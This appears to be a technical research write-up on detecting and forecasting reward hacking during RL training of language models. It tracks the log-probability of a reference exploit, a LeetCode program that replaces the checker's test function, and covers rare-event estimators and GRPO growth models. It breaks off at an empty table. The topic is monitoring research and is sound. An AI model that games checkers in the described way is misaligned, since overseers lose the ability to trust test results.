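Researchers can't compute this sum in full, so they have to use a shortcut. The simplest is to skip the reasoning and score the exploit directly after the prompt, as EleutherAI did. This takes little compute, but it measures the policy in a situation that may rarely occur during training.

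A researcher can instead put a fixed piece of reasoning before the exploit and leave the reasoning tokens out of the sum. The score then measures how likely the policy is to exploit after that reasoning. If the reasoning contains a plan to replace the test function, the exploit may be almost certain from the start of training. The curve would then stay flat and would not show changes in how often the policy comes up with such a plan.

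Scoring the reasoning too would pick up that change, but it would add a lot of noise. A hundred words of reasoning at −146 would dominate the total over a 40-token exploit at −21.4, so a small change in the wording of the reasoning could hide a large change in the exploit's log-probability. Summing the reasoning and the answer separately avoids this, but both sums still depend on one particular line of reasoning.

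### Why the curve can move for other reasons

Every training update changes the probabilities of texts that were not part of it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, express the effect of one update on the log-probability of another text as approximately

change = −η × A × K × G,

where η is the learning rate. G is the difference between the model's predictions and the training target, and K measures how strongly an update on the training text carries over to the other text. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability, and depends on its current predictions. If K is large, the two texts are similar as far as the model is concerned, and training on one moves the other.

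In one experiment, small models were fine-tuned on preferred answers to questions, and the log-probabilities of a fixed set of texts were measured every 25 updates. The log-probability of the trained answers kept rising. The models never trained on rephrased versions of those answers, worse answers to the same questions or unrelated English sentences, but the log-probabilities of these texts also rose slightly at first before falling. The log-probability of random strings of words fell from the beginning. The log-probability of an answer to a different training question kept rising, even though it didn't answer the question in the prompt.

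The early rise in an exploit's log-probability is likely to cause false alarms. A reference exploit is ordinary Python in the expected format, so training on other Python programs could raise its log-probability for a while. A trend line through the first few checkpoints would then show a steady increase unrelated to the loophole.

A curve can also fall for reasons unrelated to the exploit. One is what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an output that is already improbable, most of the freed probability goes to the most probable output, and the others usually lose probability too. Suppose that at some position the policy gives 90% to an honest continuation, 5% to the start of the exploit and 5% to a third option, and that an update penalizes only the third option. The gradient raises the raw score of each other option in proportion to its probability,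 so with a step size of 1 the honest score rises by 0.90, the exploit's rises by only 0.05, and the penalized score falls by 0.95. After rescaling, the honest continuation has about 96.8%, the exploit 2.3% and the third option 0.8%, so the exploit has lost more than half its probability even though the update didn't penalize it.

Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Every fixed answer they tracked became less probable, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. They expect squeezing to be worst when the penalized output is very improbable. It is probably milder with GRPO, which penalizes outputs that the policy has just sampled.

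Even the output that training is meant to encourage can become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In preference training, the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can grow while both fall. They trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts to answer "Yes" rather than "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, as the model switched to variants such as "yes" or the same word with a space before it. In other cases, probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

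The Llama-3-8B result shows a risk of scoring exact text. The log-probability of the token "Yes" fell by 3.5, but the model's answers were still affirmative. If the same happened to a token in a reference exploit, the exploit's log-probability would fall even though the policy exploited as often as before, in a slightly different form.

Two papers found likelihood displacement under GRPO as well. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each math question, made a single update and measured the log-probability of the correct answers again. It barely rose for many questions and fell for some. Most of the gains were much larger when the update rewarded correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, because penalizing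 those answers also lowered the probability of the tokens they shared with the correct ones.

Deng, Li and colleagues saw a longer decline in their search-engine experiments. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, the likelihood of correct responses fell steadily while the reward rose. So a kind of output can become more common even as typical examples of it become less probable. A falling log-probability for a known exploit is therefore not strong evidence that the policy is becoming less likely to exploit.

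The same mechanism could easily affect the LeetCode exploit. Its text begins with a wrong program, and a wrong program without the fake test function earns little reward. As training makes such programs less likely, it also lowers the log-probability of the first part of the reference exploit. The exploit's total log-probability could fall even while the policy becomes more likely to add a fake test function.

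### Controls

Scoring other texts at the same checkpoints helps separate these effects. The fixed texts that Ren and Sutherland tracked, which ranged from rephrased answers to shuffled words, are a good guide to which texts to choose.

Comparing the exploit's log-probability with that of an honest solution to the same problem controls for general improvement at writing Python, but imperfectly, because training rewards honest solutions directly. If the honest solution's log-probability rises faster than the exploit's, the difference (exploit minus honest) will fall even though the exploit is becoming more probable.

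Comparing the exploit with a harmless text in the same style avoids this issue. For the median problem, the harmless text could be the same wrong program followed by a short function with an ordinary name, which does not replace the checker's tests and so earns nothing extra. When the researcher subtracts one log-probability from the other, the shared program's tokens cancel exactly, leaving the difference between the log-probabilities of the two functions.

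In the 40-token example, suppose the harmless text has the same 34 routine tokens and six others at −2 each, for a sum of −15.4. Subtracting this from the exploit's sum of −21.4 gives −6.0. If the routine tokens become more likely by the same amount in both texts, raising the sums to −19.7 and −13.7, the difference is still −6.0. If the exploit's decisive tokens rise to −1 each and the harmless text's log-probability doesn't change, the difference becomes +6.0.

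The difference between the log-probabilities of the exploit and the harmless control text can also rise because the control has become less probable, so the separate curves are worth plotting too. The difference is also a poor guide to when the exploit will first appear in rollouts, because how often it is sampled depends on its own probability. The difference can rise steadily while the exploit remains too rare to be sampled.

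It also helps to plot the decisive tokens separately, because there is good evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in a small share of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both the same solutions to competition math problems. Their next-token predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions, and at more than 98% with a more conservative training method. Replacing a small share of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the improvement in accuracy, and replacing a similar share of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices removed it. The team did not test whether exploits follow the same pattern, but if they do, most of a reference exploit's tokens would be uninformative.

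The team also found that the word alone does not predict where large changes occur. "The" was among the most frequent words at positions with large changes, but almost nothing changed at most of its occurrences. A researcher therefore has to mark specific positions in the reference exploit before the run, to avoid choosing them with hindsight.

Jones and colleagues used a similar measure, the probability of one revealing word given the text before it. This takes no more compute than scoring the whole output and gives larger probabilities, but it leaves out the probability that the output reaches that word. For example, once the policy has written the name `run_tests`, the probability of an empty function body may be high from the start of training. The most informative position is usually where the exploit first departs from what the policy would otherwise write.

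### Cost

Scoring takes little compute because the text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. Qi and colleagues estimate that one extra pass of this kind over every rollout adds about 25% to training compute. Scoring an exploit, an honest solution and a harmless text for each of 50 prompts means processing 150 texts, compared with 256 rollouts in a LeetCode training step. If the texts are about as long as the rollouts and are scored every ten steps, scoring adds about 1.5% to training compute.

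A researcher who relied on sampling would at first see the example exploit about once in two billion rollouts. After its probability reached 8 in 100,000, they would see it about once in 12,000 rollouts, or once every 47 training steps. Sampling has the advantage of catching exploits worded differently from the reference.

### Numerical noise

The same model can give slightly different log-probabilities in different software. Training systems usually generate rollouts with one program, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) traces the differences to the precision of the numbers, different implementations of the same operation, and the order of addition. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. As a result, even the number of texts processed together can affect the log-probability.

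The size of the disagreement between the two programs depends heavily on the number format. BF16, the usual choice, stores numbers more coarsely than FP16. The next value above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that the average disagreement on Qwen3-4B was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16.

If these are errors per token, the log-probability of a 40-token exploit scored in BF16 would be off by about 0.08 if their signs are random and by 0.49 if they all have the same sign. The smaller figure is probably closer, because Ke and colleagues measured an average signed difference of only 0.0004 to 0.0007 per token in three similar models. Either error is small compared with a rise of 12, but on a curve that rises by 0.1 per step, even an error of 0.08 is nearly as large as the change between neighboring steps.

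Log-probabilities are noisier for long trajectories. Qi and colleagues found that the disagreement between the two programs grows with response length, and that it was about 24 times smaller in FP16. It also grew during training in runs that later collapsed, sometimes until one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Averages over sampled tokens may also understate the error for an exploit, because they mostly cover probable tokens and an exploit's decisive tokens are improbable.

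Using the same software, number format and batch size at every checkpoint removes much of the problem, because a constant error does not affect a trend. Ke and colleagues reduced the disagreement to exactly zero by using one implementation for both jobs, with operations whose results do not depend on batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities from two different programs after similar changes to both. Where such changes are impractical, scoring one checkpoint several times with different batch sizes estimates the noise, and a rise counts as a trend only if it is clearly larger than that noise.

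## From one written exploit to the chance of exploiting at all

A reference exploit is a single text, but the hack rate includes every exploit, regardless of its wording or the reasoning before it. Onset therefore depends on the class probability, which is the total probability of all outputs that count as a given kind of exploit. The probability of one text can be far below this total, and the two do not always move in the same direction.

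### One term of a long sum

For a prompt x, let E be the set of outputs that count as exploits. The class probability is

P(E | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every output y in E.

If the model reasons before it answers, each y includes the reasoning, so the same answer appears in the sum once for every line of reasoning that could lead to it. If E covers every kind of exploit, the average of P(E | x) over the training prompts is the expected hack rate.

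The probability of a reference exploit is one term of this sum. No term is negative, so it is a lower bound on the class probability, and often a very loose one. The 40-token exploit in the previous section started with a probability of 5 in 10¹⁰. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely wordings, which differ only in variable names, comments and the like. (Ten places with two choices each allow 1,024 wordings.) Together they have a probability of 5 in 10⁷. At 256 rollouts per training step, the reference wording would turn up about once in 8 million steps, but some version of the exploit would turn up about once in 7,800.

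A constant gap would not matter much for a forecast based on the trend. If s is the reference exploit's share of the class probability, then

log P(reference) = log P(E) + log s.

With 1,000 equally likely wordings, s is 0.001 and the reference curve lies 6.9 below the class curve. The two curves are parallel as long as s stays the same, but training can change s.

Suppose the reference exploit has an empty test function, but the policy samples a version that prints values instead. Wong and colleagues saw both kinds. The printing version earns the reward, so training makes it more likely and the empty version less likely.

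| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 5 in 10 million | 1% |
| Reference exploit's share of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Reference exploit's probability | 5 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Log class probability | −14.5 | −4.6 |
| Log-probability of the reference | −21.4 | −23.0 |

Exploits have become 20,000 times as common, but a researcher who tracks only the reference sees its log-probability fall by 1.6 and could conclude that exploits have become rarer. The opposite error is also possible. If the class probability halves while the reference's share of it grows from a thousandth to a tenth, the reference becomes 50 times as likely.

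A high probability for the reference exploit is more informative than a low one. If the reference has a probability of 2% on some prompt, the policy must exploit at least 2% of the time there. But the policy could still exploit by other means in most of its rollouts when the reference has a probability of one in a billion.

### More than one reference

The simplest remedy is to write several reference exploits and add their probabilities:

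P(E | x) ≥ P(y₁ | x) + P(y₂ | x) + … + P(y_K | x).

This holds if the texts are different complete outputs. If the researcher leaves out the end-of-answer marker, each term is the probability that an answer begins with that text. In that case, the sum counts some outputs twice if one text is the beginning of another.

Summing the probabilities of 50 of the 1,000 equally likely wordings would give 2.5 in 100 million, a twentieth of the class probability. This is still an underestimate, but a larger set is also more likely to include a wording whose probability later rises. Suppose one of the 50 is the printing version, and its log-probability rises from −21.4 to −7 while the other 49 fall by 1.6 each. The logarithm of the sum rises from −17.5 to −7.0. The average of the 50 log-probabilities falls by about 1.3, because it weights the 49 wordings that became less likely as heavily as the one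 that became more likely.

The remedy depends on someone having thought of the wording that wins. Even so, using a single text is common because it takes so little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on the probability of one hand-written output, as a stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer, because estimating that chance by sampling took too much compute.

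### Sampling the reasoning

For a model that reasons first, the probability of a given exploit y is an average over the lines of reasoning z that the policy produces. A researcher can estimate it by sampling m of them and scoring the exploit after each:

P(y | x) ≈ (1/m) × [P(y | x, z₁) + … + P(y | x, z_m)].

As with different prompts, the average has to be over probabilities rather than their logarithms. *RLP* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning during pretraining, proves that averaging the logarithms gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability.

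Unlike counting exploits, this method does not require sampling answers, and it can detect small changes in how likely the exploit is after ordinary reasoning. It does not help when the reasoning that leads to the exploit is itself rare. Suppose the policy's reasoning contains a plan to replace the test function in one of every 10,000 attempts, and the exploit has a probability of 0.5 after such a plan and almost zero otherwise. The true probability of the exploit is 0.00005. With 100 samples of reasoning, there is a 99% chance that none contains the plan and the estimate is close to zero. Otherwise, the estimate is usually 0.005, which is a hundred times too high.

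### Letting the policy finish the exploit

Instead of waiting for a rare opening, a researcher can supply it. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's answer or reasoning, which the model then continues. For an opening s,

P(s followed by an exploit | x) = P(s | x) × P(E | x, s).

The first factor is an ordinary log-probability score. To estimate the second, the researcher samples continuations of the opening and calculates the fraction that end in an exploit. If the opening has a probability of one in a million and 30 of 100 continuations exploit, the product is 3 in 10 million. This estimate includes every way of finishing the exploit from that opening, so it usually covers far more of the class than a single complete text does. Apart from sampling error, it is still a lower bound on the chance of exploiting at all, because exploits can also start with other openings.

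The length of the opening determines how much of the exploit is scored and how much is sampled. If the opening is empty, the method is ordinary sampling, and if it is a complete exploit, nothing remains to sample and the result is the log-probability of the reference exploit. In between, a longer opening usually makes the policy more likely to finish the exploit, but the policy is less likely to produce that opening in the first place.

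### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea from one chosen opening to a whole distribution of outputs. The researcher draws outputs from a proposal, a second model that exploits often, and gives each one a weight to correct for the difference between the two models. For n outputs drawn from a proposal q, the estimate is

P(E | x) ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y | x) / q(y | x),

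where h is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. An exploit that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the policy counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal gives some probability to every exploit that the policy could produce.

Being correct on average is a weak guarantee. Suppose the policy can replace the test function either deliberately or by accident, when it tries to add legitimate tests and happens to name its own function `run_tests`. A researcher trains the proposal model on deliberate exploits, so it rarely takes the accidental route. For simplicity, assume every output on a given route has the same weight.

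| Route | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.000002 | 500 |
| Accidental | 99 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The true class probability is 100 in a million. About 99 times out of 100, the 1,000 draws contain no accidental exploit, and the estimate comes out near one in a million, a hundred times too low. In the remaining cases, they usually contain one accidental exploit, which adds 9.9/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about a hundred times too high. The estimate is right only on average over many repetitions.

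The error is also hard to notice because the 500 planned exploits all have the same weight, so an error bar calculated from the sample would be narrow. EleutherAI's method samples openings of reasoning from a proposal and lets the policy finish them. EleutherAI gives the same explanation for why its estimates were nearly always too low.

A researcher who draws complete outputs can reuse them at every checkpoint, because whether a text exploits the checker does not depend on the policy. Only the numerators of the weights need to be recomputed. The estimate is then a weighted sum over many reference exploits, and because the texts are fixed, sampling adds no new noise at each checkpoint. However, a route missing from the sample is missing at every checkpoint, even if it is the one the policy eventually takes.

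### Finding a good proposal

The best proposal is the policy's own distribution restricted to exploits. Every weight would then equal P(E | x), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Sampling directly from this distribution is as hard as the original problem, so researchers approximate it.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by altering the activations of the model under study. They compute the average difference between its activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of this difference to its activations as it runs. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, both give the same probabilities, so only those first tokens affect the weight.

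They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They compared against only 10,000 plain samples per request, so the test provides little evidence about much rarer outputs. They also tested only models that answer without reasoning first, although they give a version of the formula for models that reason first.

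They found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. A class probability measured on one version of a coding problem may therefore be a poor guide to the probability on another.

How well do proposals cover the behavior they are supposed to imitate? Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, built a test with known answers. They sampled a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and labeled them for simple behaviors such as using a profane word. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then compared each proposal's examples of a behavior with the original model's own, using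 two averages:

- The forward KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the model's own examples, where p and q are the probabilities of an example under the model and under the proposal, both restricted to the behavior. It is large when the proposal misses common forms.
- The reverse KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the proposal's examples. It is large when the proposal favors forms that the model would rarely produce.

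None of the methods was accurate with little compute. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples overtook them after about a million, but it first requires finding those examples by sampling the original model, which a proposal is meant to avoid. These behaviors were simple enough for a text search to detect, so exploits in code are unlikely to be easier.

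The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no proposal. It generates many outputs in parallel from the original model and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It copies outputs in small, promising groups, drops some from large ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished programs, each with a weight of 0.001, have started a second function. The method could replace them with 500 copies weighing 0.00002 each, which keeps the group's total weight at 0.01. The estimated probability of the behavior is the total weight of the finished outputs that show it.

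Their experiments also show that a method set up for a narrow behavior can underestimate a broader one. They set up each method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced very toxic text, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Two methods with proposals were within 8% of the original probability but underestimated the new one by about 60%. The weighted ensemble was off by 1% to 14%, depending on how it grouped the outputs. A proposal built around a known exploit would have the same problem if the policy found a new variant.

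One weakness of the ensemble is that it needs some way to recognize promising unfinished outputs. When Liu and colleagues grouped these outputs at random, 91% of runs on one prompt returned an estimate of zero.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Much of this work builds on Wu and Hilton (2024), who studied a different kind of chance. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* estimates how often a random input makes a model produce a chosen token. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the output for a given input was fixed and only the inputs were random.

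Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To get the true probabilities, they ran it about 4.3 billion times for each kind of input. Two of their methods, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling and follow gradients to find inputs that favor the chosen token. EleutherAI's write-up credits these two to "Roger and Grosse (2025)", but they come from Wu and Hilton. The other two fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolate into its tail, without searching for examples.

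Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, but Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever nobody can find an example. They illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

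Later work confirmed that failed searches are a problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no example and returns zero. The better of the two extrapolation methods tends to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. The paper proposes splitting the event into stages inside the model's activation space, so that an event with a probability of one in 100,000 could be split into five stages, each with a probability of 0.1 given the one before. This method had less bias, but the extrapolation method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. The method that overestimates might well suit a warning system for reward hacking better, since a missed warning probably does more harm than an unnecessary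 check.

None of these input-side methods applies directly to exploits. Wu and Hilton used inputs of independently drawn tokens and single-token outputs, whereas an exploit is a long output to a fixed prompt from the training set.

### The propensity bound

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt (2025), of the nonprofit research lab Transluce, used a proposal distribution to get a lower bound, which they call the propensity bound (PRBO), instead of an estimate. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it bounds how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language.

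Bounds of this kind come from averaging the logarithms of the weights. If a proposal q produces only exploits, then

log P(E | x) ≥ average over q of [log P(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The gap between the two sides is the reverse KL divergence described above, so the bound is exact when the proposal perfectly imitates the policy's own exploits. In the two-route example, suppose the proposal always writes the same planned exploit, and that this one text accounts for the whole planned route. The true value is log(0.0001) = −9.2, but the bound is log(0.000001) = −13.8, which is no better than the log-probability of a reference exploit. A more varied proposal would cover more of the class, and a single huge weight would then affect the bound much less than it would affect the importance sampling estimate.

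Transluce wanted to find prompts that draw out rare behavior, so it used reinforcement learning to train other models to write them. A reward for success alone would almost always have been zero. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explained that the bound provides a smoother reward. Tracking an exploit's log-probability has a similar purpose, since both measure progress toward a behavior before it appears. But the bound can rise either because the class probability is rising or because the policy's exploits are becoming more like the proposal's.

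### A game with 156 possible moves

Much of the difficulty comes from the enormous number of possible texts. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), an exploratory study with a single random seed, removes this difficulty for single guesses by using a word-guessing game in which the model can choose only from a list of 156 words. The probability that its next guess belongs to a given set is a sum of at most 156 known numbers, so the calculation misses no alternative wording. Six guesses without repeats still allow about 13 trillion sequences, so the study used importance sampling to evaluate complete games.

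The study recorded 2,000 games by an honest policy that made 15% of its guesses at random, so that every word had some chance of appearing. It reweighted these games to estimate how other policies would score on a flawed reward, which gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong position. To weight a game, it divided the new policy's probability of each guess by the recorded policy's, then multiplied the ratios together.

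The random guesses give each word a probability of at least about 0.001. If a new policy chooses a word at that minimum half the time, guessing it multiplies the game's weight by about 520, and two such guesses multiply it by about 270,000. A few games can then dominate the estimate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted games that would be as informative. The study divided it by 2,000 and considered an estimate reliable if the result was at least 0.05.

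| Policy | Effective sample size (share of games) | Estimated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, similar to the recorded policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Honest, much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games, but slowly | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

All three hacking policies lost almost all coverage, even though every probability in the calculation was exact. Some of their estimates were still close to the measured scores, but nothing in the recorded games justified trusting those estimates more than the one for the mild hacker. A low effective sample size was not a sign of hacking either, because the much better honest player also fell below the threshold.

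The hacking policies may have been unusually far from the honest one, because seven attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning failed and the study instead trained policies to imitate a scripted cheat. A policy that drifts into hacking over many updates would at first stay closer to its earlier versions, so recent rollouts might cover it better. But reweighting rollouts recorded before any exploit has appeared still can't estimate how common exploits are, because h = 0 for every one of them.

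## How training turns a small probability into onset

Even an exact class probability describes only how often the policy exploits now. To predict when onset will occur, a forecaster also needs to know how fast training will change that probability, which depends on whether the policy has sampled any exploits yet. Until it has, no exploit has been rewarded, and the probability can change only as a side effect of updates on other outputs. Once exploits appear in the rollouts, rewarding them raises their probability directly.

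### Before discovery

A GRPO update is a sum of one term per sampled rollout, so an exploit that the policy has never sampled contributes nothing to it. The exploit's probability still changes, because the same weights produce every output.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a formula that includes this spillover. They treat training as a smooth climb in expected reward. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. The log-odds of q, which compare exploits with correct answers rather than with everything else, change at the rate

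a(1−a) × (leakage + q × distance).

The distance term measures how much the weight changes that favor exploits differ from those that favor correct answers, and it is never negative. The leakage term is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers, and negative if it does the opposite. While exploits are very rare, q is close to zero and only the leakage term remains. At this stage, an exploit can therefore become more or less likely relative to correct answers, and knowing how much reward it receives doesn't help predict which.

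In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that training made rare actions more likely in some cases and less likely in others. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and the key will never work, so after two failures the better choice is to try the other tool, a hammer. Switching tools is intended behavior, not an exploit, but it is similarly a rewarded action that the model rarely tries. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

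In another run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of nine kinds of obstacle, yet the probability that it would do so rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned from the other obstacles to switch tools after a failure, and it applied the habit everywhere. An exploit could spread in the same way, so the log-probability of a reference exploit on one problem may jump because training rewards exploits on others.

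The falling probabilities in the unsuccessful runs would have been falsely reassuring. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave models with an equally rare switch four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch.

With N rollouts per training step, an exploit of probability p appears about once every 1/(Np) steps, so more rollouts shorten the wait for the first one. During that wait, scoring a reference exploit can be more informative than counting exploits in the rollouts. Once exploits appear regularly, counting them measures the probability of the whole class, including exploits worded differently from the reference.

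The LeetCode policy hardly had such a period. It tried the exploit every four or five steps from the start, so anyone checking the rollouts for it could have seen it about 80 steps before hacking took hold. The log-probability is most useful for much rarer exploits, but there is no particular reason for reward to raise the log-probability of those.

### How fast reward amplifies an exploit

A simplified policy shows what happens after discovery. Suppose that it exploits with probability p on every prompt, that an exploit earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that training adjusts only the log-odds, z = log(p/(1−p)). The expected reward is then p. The plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward with respect to z:

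change in z per step = η × p(1−p),

where η is the learning rate. This is a special case of a formula in Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, in which an action's raw score changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward.

A rare exploit therefore grows slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom samples it, so z rises by only about ηp per step, and a given rise in z adds little to p while p is small. These two effects together make p grow by about ηp² per step, so 1/p falls by about η per step. Getting from a starting probability p₀ to a high one takes about 1/(ηp₀) steps, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

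If z instead rose by a fixed amount c at every step, the log-odds would rise linearly and reach zero, a hack rate of 50%, after about log(1/p₀)/c steps. Making the exploit ten times rarer initially would add only 2.3/c steps, however rare it already was.

GRPO lies between the two. In a group of G rollouts with k exploits, the average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that for a policy with a single log-odds parameter z, the push on z then equals that standard deviation. In a group of 16, one exploit gives a push of 0.24, nearly half the maximum of 0.5, which occurs with eight exploits. A group with no exploits or only exploits gives no push.

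Averaging over the possible values of k gives two simple limits:

- When pG is far below 1, a group contains one exploit with probability of about pG and almost never contains more. The average push is pG × √(G−1)/G, or p√(G−1).
- When pG is far above 1, the share of exploits in each group is close to p, and the average push is about √(p(1−p)).

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for small p differently. In that range, GRPO follows the plain gradient multiplied by √(G−1), or 3.9 for groups of 16, and the time to onset still grows as 1/p₀. If groups are large enough for the square-root limit to apply from the start, the time grows as 1/√p₀ instead.

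The table shows how many steps a policy takes to reach a hack rate of 50% under each kind of push. Each column is scaled so that a policy starting at 10% takes 10 steps.

| Starting probability | Constant push | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 21 | 37 | 57 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 118 | 470 | 760 |
| 0.01% | 42 | 375 | 4,500 | 7,500 |

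Extrapolating the log-odds with a straight line works only under the constant push. Under the plain gradient, a policy that starts at 0.1% takes about 380 steps to reach 0.2%, then only about 380 more to reach 50%. A straight line through the log-odds at steps 0 and 380 would put onset about 3,400 steps after step 380, nearly nine times the actual distance. GRPO with groups of 16 has the same problem, because its push is also proportional to p while exploits are rare.

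These results depend on the strong assumptions that the policy exploits equally often on every prompt, only exploits earn reward, every exploit earns the same amount, and the learning rate is constant. Bay and Yearick also leave out some features of real training, including clipping, which limits the effect of a single update, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the use of rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a weak push can still produce an update of ordinary size. This may bring real curves closer to those a constant push would produce.

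The assumption that only exploits earn reward can matter a great deal. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, applied the plain gradient to a choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. These could stand for an exploit, an almost complete honest solution and a failure. With starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy needed over 7,000 updates to move away from the inferior actions. In earlier work, Mei and colleagues had swapped the first two probabilities, to 5% and 1%, and the policy converged quickly. The more common of the two good actions takes over first. If that is the honest solution, the exploit is still rare and its reward is now only slightly above average, so each update raises its probability very little.

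The derivation also follows the average update, while a real run depends on which rollouts it samples. In the puzzle experiments, 210 runs had a rare switch. Of these, 138 did not learn to use it on any of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned to use it on all nine, and only 19 learned to use it on some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's chance of learning the switch from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability w, a group of G attempts adds 1−(1−w)^G to this number. The chance of learning the switch was 10% when the expected number was about 10, 50% when it was 35, and 90% when it was 80.

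For comparison, the LeetCode policy's starting rate of 0.09% gives about 0.23 such groups per step, so reaching 35 groups would take about 150 steps if the rate stayed constant. Hacking began after 80 to 100 steps, which is plausible because the rate rises during training. This agreement is weak evidence, since the required number of groups changes with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size. Still, one or two sampled exploits probably aren't enough to make hacking inevitable.

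### The planted words

Prime Intellect's experiments with hidden rewards for single words provide a rough check on these growth laws. In one set of runs, the company asked Llama 3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. The prompt set no other constraints, so the word was almost the only source of reward. The table shows how many steps it took for each word to appear in 50% of outputs, alongside the predictions of three growth laws. Each law is fitted to the word "forgotten", so only the other rows test it.

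| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Average log-odds gain per step | Constant push | GRPO, very large groups | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
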